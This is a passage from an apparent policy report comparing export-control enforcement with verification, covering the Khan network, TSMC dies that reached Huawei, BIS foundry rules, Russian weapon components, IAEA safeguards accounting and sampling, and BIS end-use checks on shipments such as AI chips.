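Britain and the United States knew far more than the countries where the work was done. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that by July 2002 the government's intelligence committee believed Khan was running the network through Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. That was five months before the first of SCOPE's four shipments. The CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police until 10 November 2003, after the last shipment had left. An earlier raid would have warned suppliers and customers they had not yet identified. But the network went on trading for more than a year, and outsiders cannot tell what else it delivered in that time.

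The prosecutions that followed were slow and the results modest.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardoned in February 2004 after a televised confession; under house arrest until 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | Held without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
| Gotthard Lerch, engineer | Germany | Sentenced in 2008 to five and a half years |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, engineers | South Africa | Suspended sentences of 18 and 13 years, in 2007 and 2008 |
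| Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Convicted in 2012 under a plea agreement; no further time in prison |

In January 2009, about five years after the network stopped operating, the United States also imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies.

The network's division of work also made it hard to prosecute. To convict a man who had supplied one set of parts, prosecutors had to prove that he knew what they were for, and intelligence agencies often held the best evidence of that. In 2007 the Swiss government had many of the Tinners' files destroyed, saying that the weapon designs among them were too dangerous to keep, and the case took five more years.

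### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Most companies that design chips do not make them. They send the design to a foundry, which prints it on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, the small rectangles that carry the circuits. A packaging company then assembles one or more dies, sometimes with memory, into a finished chip. The foundry may never see the product its die goes into.

In 2020 the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this effectively stopped foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest of them, had to stop producing Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processor. Two years later Huawei began selling a successor, the 910B, which CSET believed was made in China.

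In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B and found a TSMC die inside. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that reportedly matched the die, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the House Select Committee on China (2026), in a letter from its chairman to BIS, calls Sophgo a Huawei front company and says TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for it.

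Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The research firm SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim both put the number at about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. That would be enough for about 1.5 million of Huawei's later 910C processors, which use two dies each.

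A rough calculation makes both figures plausible. A 910B die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a standard wafer. At $10,000 a wafer, a common estimate for this generation of manufacturing, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, or about 4 million dies. Between half and three-quarters of those would have to work to yield 2 to 3 million usable dies, which is reasonable for such a large die. The check is not fully independent, because the committee took its $500 million figure from SemiAnalysis.

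This leak was probably larger than all the smuggling of finished chips in the same period. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even 2 million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs. The 910C is somewhat weaker than Nvidia's best chips of the time, but not by enough to offset the difference in numbers.

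It is unclear how much TSMC should have noticed. It had manufactured the original Ascend 910, so it had a design to compare suspicious ones with. But BIS has acknowledged that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that it is difficult to judge a chip's performance from the file. TSMC still faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, according to the committee's letter. US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so that figure is consistent with $500 million of wafers.

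### Making the foundry prove that a chip is harmless

Before the Huawei case became public, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS conceded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that this test was inadequate, because chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled level of performance and a packaging company could combine dies that each looked harmless.

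The new rule, issued in January 2025, reversed the burden of proof. It presumed that any logic chip exported by a foundry or packager was a controlled data-centre chip if it was made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced. The exporter could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the chip's designer, if the designer met the conditions for being "authorised", or if the foundry or a BIS-approved packager confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS chose these criteria because manufacturers can check them without relying on the customer's word.

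BIS added more supervision for the newer design companies. Foundries exporting to authorised designers must run extra checks on them and report to the government, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The same month, BIS put 16 companies, including Sophgo, on the Entity List. Authorised status is meant to be temporary. After a deadline, a designer keeps it for only 180 days after applying for full approval, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has since moved that deadline from April to the end of December 2026, so the looser arrangement has lasted longer than planned.

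For more than a year it was also unclear whether the foundry rule fully applied. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the January 2025 framework, which BIS never enforced. In August 2026 the committee's chairman wrote to BIS that a foundry could think the agency had dropped the foundry rule too. As far as he knew, TSMC and the others had kept complying, and they had good reason to, because TSMC, the largest, faced a possible billion-dollar penalty.

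The November 2026 rule removed the ambiguity and closed two of the ways around the presumption. A transistor count from a foundry or packager is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia, another restricted country, or one of the five countries newly subject to licensing. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from using design companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips in pieces that each fall below the limit. BIS had approved 24 packagers worldwide to do these counts, six of them Korean, so those firms lose business too.

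Chinese designers still have two options. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, explains that a company can ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and that foundries can keep making any chip BIS finds is not controlled. At least two listed Chinese companies have told investors that their classified chips are still in production. Otherwise, the foundry must apply for a licence case by case. Companies with headquarters in mainland China cannot apply to become approved designers.

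TSMC soon decided to halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Samsung also told some Chinese customers that it was pausing shipments, according to 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how much either company has held back.

Phones, cars and optical networks, as well as data centres, use chips from these generations. A product director in Shenzhen told 经济观察报 that licences for consumer chips would probably be granted, but no one could say when, and that a delay of several months could disrupt product launches in the first half of 2027. Some networking chips that have lost their exemption contain only a few billion transistors. BIS was right to distrust a transistor count just below 30 billion, but it could have kept an exemption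 with a much lower limit for chips like these. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

Some evidence suggests that losing TSMC has hurt Huawei. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, where the 910C used two of about 665. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks this is probably because Huawei now depends more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which gets fewer working dies from a wafer when the dies are large. SMIC also has little spare capacity, as its factories ran at 97.3 percent utilisation in the third quarter of 2026, according to 经济观察报.

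### Western components in Russian weapons

The foundry rule is workable because only a few companies can make advanced chips, but the ordinary electronics found in Russian missiles and drones are sold to millions of buyers. In August 2022 RUSI, a London defence institute, reported that researchers examining 27 Russian military systems had found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. Only about 80 were subject to US export controls. Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of such parts, which listed well over 4,000 by 2025. The increase does not prove that more parts are reaching Russia, since investigators find more kinds of component as they take apart more wreckage.

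Counts of individual pieces are much larger. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched on the night of 5 October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign components, or about 187 each. Nobody can have counted these one by one, so the figure presumably comes from multiplying the number of parts found in captured examples by the number of weapons launched. Its precision is misleading, but the scale is plausible.

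A part recovered from wreckage usually carries its maker's name and often a date code. A chip made in 2023, for example, cannot have come from a stockpile Russia built before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. But the date does not show who bought the chip. Manufacturers sell mostly to distributors, who may have thousands of customers, and brokers resell what those customers don't use, so after two or three sales the manufacturer's records no longer help. Giving every part its own serial number would be impractical because the industry sells about a trillion semiconductors a year, many for less than a dollar.

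To narrow the problem, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up a common list of the goods that Russia needs most for its weapons. The list reached 50 customs codes in 2024. That year the EU also began requiring exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban resale to Russia in many of their contracts.

The controls have mostly raised Russia's costs rather than cut off its supply. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of such battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their level before sanctions. But the Bank of Finland's research institute found that the prices of controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by nearly 90 percent between 2021 and 2024, against less than 10 percent for sales to other countries. Russia was therefore getting less for roughly the same spending, which is still useful in a long war.

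### What mismatched trade figures can show

Tracing individual parts is slow, so investigators also look for diversion in national trade statistics. Every international sale should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's records. The importer's figure is normally a little higher, because it includes freight and insurance. If it is much lower, the goods may have gone somewhere else.

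In May 2023 the Financial Times compared the EU's recorded exports of controlled goods to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia with those countries' import figures. Only about half of the roughly $2 billion in exports appeared as imports. Lorries from the EU to Central Asia usually cross Russia, and the simplest explanation is that much of the cargo stayed there. The following month the EU banned a range of sensitive exports from passing through Russia.

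Trade between China and Kyrgyzstan shows how easily the same method can mislead. For 2022, China recorded about $15 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan, while Kyrgyzstan recorded only about $4 billion of imports from China. The ratio was nearly the same in 2019, when the figures were about $6.3 billion and $1.7 billion and far fewer goods were under sanctions, so the 2022 gap doesn't show that $11 billion of Chinese goods went secretly to Russia. Much of the gap exists because importers declare low values to save on duty and Kyrgyz bazaars have long resold Chinese clothes and shoes across the region with little paperwork.

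A mismatch can also have ordinary causes. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, so the two countries count them in different years. Two customs services may file the same machine under different codes. Importing countries often record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where it is going. If a Kazakh firm buys a German machine from a Polish dealer, Kazakhstan may record an import from Germany while Poland records an export to Kazakhstan. The best evidence is a gap that opens in a few controlled goods soon after a control takes effect, while the gap in uncontrolled goods stays the same.

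Matching figures do not rule out diversion, either. If a trader imports a shipment properly and then sends it on to Russia, the figures for the first leg still match. The $2 billion comparison could only have detected goods that never arrived.

### Catch-all controls, reports and registers

An ordinary catch-all control would not have stopped SCOPE if the police were right that its managers neither knew nor suspected what the parts were for. But many catch-all laws also let the government tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. If Malaysia had had such a law and Britain had shared what it knew in July 2002, Malaysian officials could have stopped all four shipments without proving what the parts were for. Catch-all controls are therefore most useful to governments that have good intelligence or receive it from allies.

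The foreign direct product rule addresses a different weakness, the lack of a law that applies where the goods are made. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced computing in November 2026. The rule worked on TSMC in 2020 because TSMC needs American equipment and has much to lose, but a small broker selling one-dollar parts can close and reopen under another name. Even TSMC could comply only when it knew whose chip it was making.

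Supplier reporting could provide some of this missing knowledge, because an agency that receives reports from many firms can see when several odd orders trace back to one customer. After the Khan network was exposed, the IAEA set up a unit to study covert nuclear procurement and began asking companies, through their governments, to share suspicious enquiries. Companies take part voluntarily, so those with the most to hide have no reason to report.

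An agency also needs people to read the reports. CNAS compared BIS's enforcement budget of about $55 million a year with the roughly $140 million in likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases. If BIS required more reports without hiring more analysts, it would mostly add to a backlog of unread reports. CNAS also recommends rewarding employees who report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. That looks worth trying, since workers on the factory floor at SCOPE were the ones who saw the drawings disappear.

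Registers of company ownership would help connect orders placed through different firms, but progress on them has been poor. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened member states' ownership registers to the general public. American exporters also have less reason to look for hidden owners while the Affiliates Rule, with its 50 percent ownership test, is suspended. BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). However, a register might have done little in the Huawei case, because Sophgo was a real design company and could have passed the chips on regardless of who owned it.

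A register of serial numbers is practical for advanced chips because companies sell them in millions rather than trillions, and each one costs thousands of dollars. CNAS proposes that BIS require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership. If a chip then turned up in the wrong country, investigators could ask its last registered owner what happened. American police can similarly trace a gun to its first retail buyer, but they often lose the trail when that buyer has sold it privately.

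A smuggler will not report a sale to the register. The register would keep listing the chip under its last honest or apparently honest owner until someone found it in a customs search, a repair shop or a data centre. The register would speed up investigations and give first buyers a reason to be careful about whom they sell to, but it could not by itself reveal that a chip had moved.

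## Counting declared nuclear material

Like the proposed chip register, nuclear safeguards start with records the owner keeps, but IAEA inspectors also visit the plants to check those records.

### What the state declares

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state gives the IAEA an opening report on all its nuclear material and then reports every change. According to the IAEA's glossary, full accounting starts only after mined uranium has been purified enough to enrich or make into fuel. Before that point, the agreement mostly requires the state to report imports and exports.

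The government also describes each plant, including its layout, the material it will handle and how the operator will measure that material. Inspectors compare this description with the building, ideally during construction, while they can still see where the pipes go. They also use the description to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for them to check everything that enters and leaves.

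Under an older rule, a state could wait to give the IAEA design information about a new facility until 180 days before the first nuclear material was due to arrive. The current rule requires the first design information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the current rule in 2021, and it has kept inspectors out of one of its enrichment plants and has not shown them the design, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

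The IAEA's definition of diversion under these agreements includes the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown". The state therefore has to explain where missing material went, and the IAEA does not have to prove that it went into a bomb.

### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot trace every gram, so the IAEA plans its checks around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the weight of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 is called "highly enriched".

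The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon it should detect a diversion. It bases them on estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
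| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Converting a compound into metal parts would take one to three weeks, so in principle a state could remove the material just after a monthly inspection and finish the parts before the next one. But these conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They apply to a state that has already built and tested its workshops, and they exclude transport and weapon assembly.

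On 13 June 2025, when Israel began its attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), or roughly ten and a half significant quantities of 25 kg each. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium, and those 8 kg contain less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

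Iran's uranium was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, and Iran would have had to convert it to metal before making bombs. Enriching it further, to the level of about 90 percent that weapon designers prefer, would have left some of the uranium-235 behind in the waste. But the stock was large enough for the one-month goal to matter a great deal. The IAEA (2026) had told Iran at the end of July 2025 that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue, and almost a year later inspectors still had not made one.

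Critics have long argued that the significant quantities are too large. The US Department of Energy has said publicly that 4 kg of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one weapon, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg allows for losses in manufacturing, which makes it defensible for a state building its first bomb but harder to defend for one with experienced designers. The main argument against a lower threshold is the cost of checking many more items.

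### Seals and cameras

Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors seal the containers they have verified. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they can treat the contents as unchanged. The seal should show whether someone has opened the container, though it will not stop a determined operator from doing so. Cameras cover places where seals are impractical, such as a cooling pond where cranes regularly move used fuel.

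An unbroken record of this kind is called continuity of knowledge, and it can be very hard to restore once lost. Operators eventually load used fuel into thick storage casks, where inspectors can no longer easily examine it. Inspectors therefore verify the fuel before it goes in and often put two independent systems on the cask, so that no one has to reopen it if one seal or camera fails.

Much of the recent progress has saved inspectors time. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a new seal that inspectors can check on the spot. They had to send the older metal type back to headquarters. At five storage sites, lasers detect anyone entering the area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. Many cameras and sensors now transmit data to the agency's offices, and software helps review the images at seven Canadian facilities.

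The agency says its monitoring systems and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. This figure reflects equipment failures, so it would not fall if a government told the inspectors to leave.

### How many containers to check

When inspectors need to measure items, they usually choose them at random. They aim for a given detection probability, which is normally the chance of finding at least one falsified item if a state has diverted one significant quantity. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes detection probability as the IAEA's primary measure of effectiveness.

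Suppose a store has N containers and someone has emptied d of them. If inspectors check n containers, any one of the empty ones has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping, and the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors decide what chance of missing them all they can accept, call it β, and solve for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 10 of 1,000 containers are empty and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05 and they must check about 259. The formula is slightly inexact because it treats each empty container's chance of going unchecked as independent of the others. If one empty container goes unchecked, the rest are slightly more likely to be checked. The exact answer in this example is 258. Krieger and Burr examine how much the error matters in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

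Inspectors do not know d, so they calculate it from the significant quantity. *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course (Geist, 2017), gives the example of a power station with 100 fresh fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A diverter would have to take 15 assemblies to get the significant quantity of 75 kg. Inspectors count all 100 assemblies but need to test only five for a 50 percent chance of detection.

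Plutonium requires much more inspection. Geist lists a detection probability of 90 percent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50 percent for less sensitive material, and 20 percent for checks of that less sensitive material's seals. If each of 100 containers held a full significant quantity of plutonium, a thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 90 to have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

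Under the same formula, a lower significant quantity would require a larger sample. If five missing containers out of 1,000, rather than ten, were enough for a bomb, the sample needed for 95 percent confidence would rise from 259 containers to 451.

If each inspection has a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion, a state that leaves dummy fuel assemblies in place through three independent inspections has a one in eight chance of escaping detection. Low-enriched uranium also needs months of further processing before it can be used in a weapon, so inspectors can expect another opportunity to detect the diversion. Later inspections are less reassuring if the state plans to leave the treaty soon anyway and needs only a short head start.

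A diverter could also take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few, so inspectors use methods of different precision. A quick radiation test can show that a container is empty, and a more careful one can check the declared amount to within about 10 percent. To detect differences of around 1 percent, inspectors send a small sample to a laboratory.

Inspectors need few of the expensive measurements. Geist describes a set of 200 items averaging 5 kg, for which the IAEA's software recommends six quick tests, three careful ones and a single laboratory analysis. A diverter who took 75 kg evenly from all 200 items would remove 7.5 percent of each. The 10 percent test would probably miss that, but laboratory analysis would reveal the shortage in any item inspectors sent for it.

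These plans usually assume that every item in a group contains the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* tests that assumption. A diverter would do best to take the fullest items. If the ten fullest fuel assemblies in Geist's power station held 7.5 kg of uranium-235 each, a diverter would need only those ten, and testing five assemblies would give a detection probability of only about 40 percent. This is a bigger concern with drums of scrap than with fuel assemblies, which are fairly uniform.

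The formula would work equally well for servers in a data centre.

### Why a large plant's books never balance exactly

A sampling plan is most straightforward where operators keep material in separate, countable items, as at most reactors. Enrichment, fuel and reprocessing plants handle it as gas, powder or liquid, and some of it sticks to the equipment. At these plants, inspectors look at material unaccounted for, which is what remains when the closing stock is subtracted from what the books say should be there:

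Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and measures 597 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. That could be theft, but all four figures have some measurement error. If the combined error is typically about 2 kg, a 3 kg gap is unremarkable, and a plant that reported a gap of exactly zero every year would be more suspicious.

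The accounting error grows with the size of the plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA has traditionally expected an accounting error of about 1 percent at plants of this type, which would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the loss must be about 3.3 times the typical error. On annual accounts alone, that is roughly 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

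More frequent accounting helps. If the same plant could balance its material accounts every month with the same percentage error, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. But that is still nearly three significant quantities, and a diverter could spread the removals over many months. Operators also cannot empty a plant every month to measure its contents. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, process sensors and quick analysis of samples. The IAEA and Japan do this analysis together in a laboratory at Rokkasho.

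Some shortfalls have innocent explanations that take a long time to find. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had collected inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, and the operator spent years recovering it. In April 2005, after a shortfall appeared in the accounts, operators at the Thorp plant in Britain found that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed concrete chamber, probably over several months. In both cases, the plant could not promptly account for enough plutonium to make several bombs.

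These cases support critics who think the IAEA cannot meet its own goals at large reprocessing plants by accounting alone. The agency's best answer is that a diverter would also have to defeat the cameras and sensors. That is a fair point, but nobody can estimate the combined chance of detection with much confidence.

### What the IAEA concluded for 2025

Each year the IAEA combines its inspection results with other information, such as trade data and satellite images, and draws a conclusion about each state. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This requires finding no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

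For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, the same number as for 2024, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 states with both instruments. It could not draw any conclusion about the material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

A government can fail to receive the IAEA's broader conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine did not receive it because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The IAEA still found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

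Nearly all countries now have safeguards agreements. According to the IAEA, 191 states had agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Three NPT members had none at that point. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought agreements into force in 2026, which should leave only one without.

But counting countries makes safeguards coverage look more complete than it is. The IAEA says it applies safeguards only to particular items and plants in India, Israel and Pakistan. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT offer some of their facilities for inspection, and the IAEA selects from those. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, reports that the IAEA applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five in 2024. These eight countries hold most of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

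Even where safeguards cover everything, the IAEA does not inspect every state equally. Its analysts work out how each state could obtain one significant quantity and how long each route would take. Routes of two years or less get more attention than those of five years or more, especially if they involve separated plutonium or enrichment. By June 2025 the agency had used the latest version of this method for 45 states.

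Russia and some other governments have objected to country-by-country planning, fearing that political judgements would influence it. The IAEA replies that it uses the same technical factors for every state and makes no judgement about a state's intentions. It seems right to scrutinize a country with an enrichment plant more closely than one with a hospital reactor. However, one of the factors is how well the state has cooperated, which is harder to score objectively than the number of centrifuges.

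### Small quantities protocols

Many countries have almost no nuclear material, so regular inspections there would waste money. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures for such countries. A state can qualify with up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is one significant quantity.

The original text excused a state from giving the IAEA an opening report on its nuclear material and suspended the agency's right to inspect, so the IAEA had to rely on the government's word that there was little to inspect. In 2005 the agency's board called this a weakness and approved a new text. The new version restores the opening report and the right to inspect, and a state that is planning a nuclear facility cannot use it.

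The board could not impose the new text because each state must agree to change its own protocol. By June 2025, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the original. Saudi Arabia, which has been building a research reactor, gave up its protocol in 2024 and so came under the full procedures.

The IAEA stopped drawing conclusions for states with the old text in its report for 2024, having decided that it could no longer do so credibly nearly 20 years after the board's decision. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the number of states for which the agency drew conclusions fell from 189 for 2023 to 175 for 2024. The drop means that the earlier conclusions about the states concerned were weaker than they looked, not that those states had become more dangerous.

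Most of these states probably have nothing worth inspecting, so the practical risk is small. But amending the protocol takes very little effort, and a state that has not done so after two decades is leaving a gap that somebody else might use.

### Staff and money

The IAEA has recently spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, plus voluntary contributions, and has fewer than 300 inspectors. The regular-budget spending works out to around €50,000 for each of about 3,000 field verifications a year, though it also pays for laboratories and analysts. According to Xinhua, the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

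Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023 at more than 1,300 sites, an average of about 11 days per site. But a large reprocessing plant needs inspectors almost constantly, so many smaller sites get far fewer days.

More countries want nuclear power, but the inspectorate would be slow to expand. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and only 11 completed it in the year to June 2025. The agency's safeguards equipment and other registered items cost over €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its assets will cost more than governments have contributed in the past.

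Budget pressure already affects how the IAEA plans safeguards. When the agency revised its plans for individual states, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost every case. The agency attributes this partly to better targeting, which is plausible, but also says safeguards had to stay within existing resources. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many visits it would make with more money.

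### Material outside the accounts

A state's accounts can balance while it makes material for a bomb. If an enrichment plant processes undeclared uranium and removes the product without recording it, the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock of declared material are all still correct, and material unaccounted for would be zero. Inspectors could not detect this by checking the accounts, but they might with cameras or samples from the plant.

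The rules also let a state take declared material out of safeguards for some military uses, such as fuel for submarine reactors. The state must inform the IAEA, agree on arrangements with it and promise not to use the material in weapons. The agency is negotiating such arrangements with states that plan to build nuclear-powered vessels. The details of these arrangements matter because a submarine reactor can contain several significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors may not be able to see for decades.

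Sampling cannot detect undeclared material either. A 95 percent chance of finding an empty container applies only to the containers on the list, and even checking all 1,000 would not uncover a plant elsewhere. Until 1991, inspectors regularly found Iraq's declared nuclear fuel in order while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, the site where the inspectors were counting the fuel.

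## Checking where chips are after delivery

No treaty gives inspectors the right to count AI chips the way the IAEA counts nuclear fuel assemblies. The United States relies on end-use checks by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and Congress is considering a bill that could add technical checks on chips' locations.

### How BIS carries out a check

BIS does some checks before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, but does most after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer schedules the visit with the US embassy and the host government.

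Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the licence, the invoice, the shipping papers and a description or photographs of the goods. The officer then looks for the goods at their declared destination and collects evidence of how the company is using them. For AI servers, that should mean matching serial numbers as well as counting the servers.

The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A favourable rating means the company is complying with its licence and the export rules. An unfavourable rating means the officer saw signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else. An "unverified" rating means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or was not at its address.

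BIS is supposed to put companies with unfavourable or unverified ratings on an internal watch list, so that it examines their later licence applications more closely. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation. BIS can put an unverified company on the public Unverified List, which bars exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it.

Advance notice weakens these checks more for some violations than for others. An operator that had sent thousands of servers to China would struggle to get them back in a few weeks, but one that was renting servers to a forbidden customer could pause the work for a day.

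Trade-promotion staff, rather than BIS officers, make some of the visits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in a study of firearms exports that the same official might introduce an American seller to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

### When a government refuses

In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for uncooperative governments. According to JD Supra, if a check does not take place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS begins to put the company on the Unverified List. If the government still prevents the check 60 days after the listing, BIS begins to move the company to the more restrictive Entity List. This gives the company a strong reason to lobby its government to allow the check, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

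The policy seems to have worked in China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes a BIS official as saying that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy and that BIS completed more than 130 in the year after it. BIS had put pressure on China by adding 31 Chinese companies to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which probably explains part of the increase.

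The threat didn't work on Russia, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. By then the United States had already cut off most of its technology exports to Russia, so the companies had little left to lose.

Officers who are allowed to carry out a check may still have too little time. A former Commerce Department official said China's commerce ministry sometimes gave American officials only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

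### What BIS did with the results

The inspector general's auditors examined how BIS handled checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 676 checks, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS argued that finding problems in almost 20 percent of cases showed the checks were effective. The figure does show that officers can find problems when they look, but it doesn't measure how common diversion is, because BIS picked these shipments for seeming risky. Nobody knows how many of the 544 favourable ratings were mistaken.

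The auditors found that BIS often failed to act on bad results. It had left 15 of the companies with unverified ratings off its watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigation linked to them. In one case, a company supposedly in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS's request for a check. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and exposing a false address achieves little if the company can order again without BIS noticing.

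BIS also chose its targets haphazardly. Eight specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and one looked back 12 months while another went back as far as five years. BIS has agreed to write proper procedures and says it is working on automated tools.

Auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS rejected the recommendation because it said a numerical target would encourage officers to rush. That is a reasonable objection to a quota, but the recommendation was closer to the IAEA's practice of calculating its sample sizes from a chosen detection probability.

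### How many checks, and how many chips

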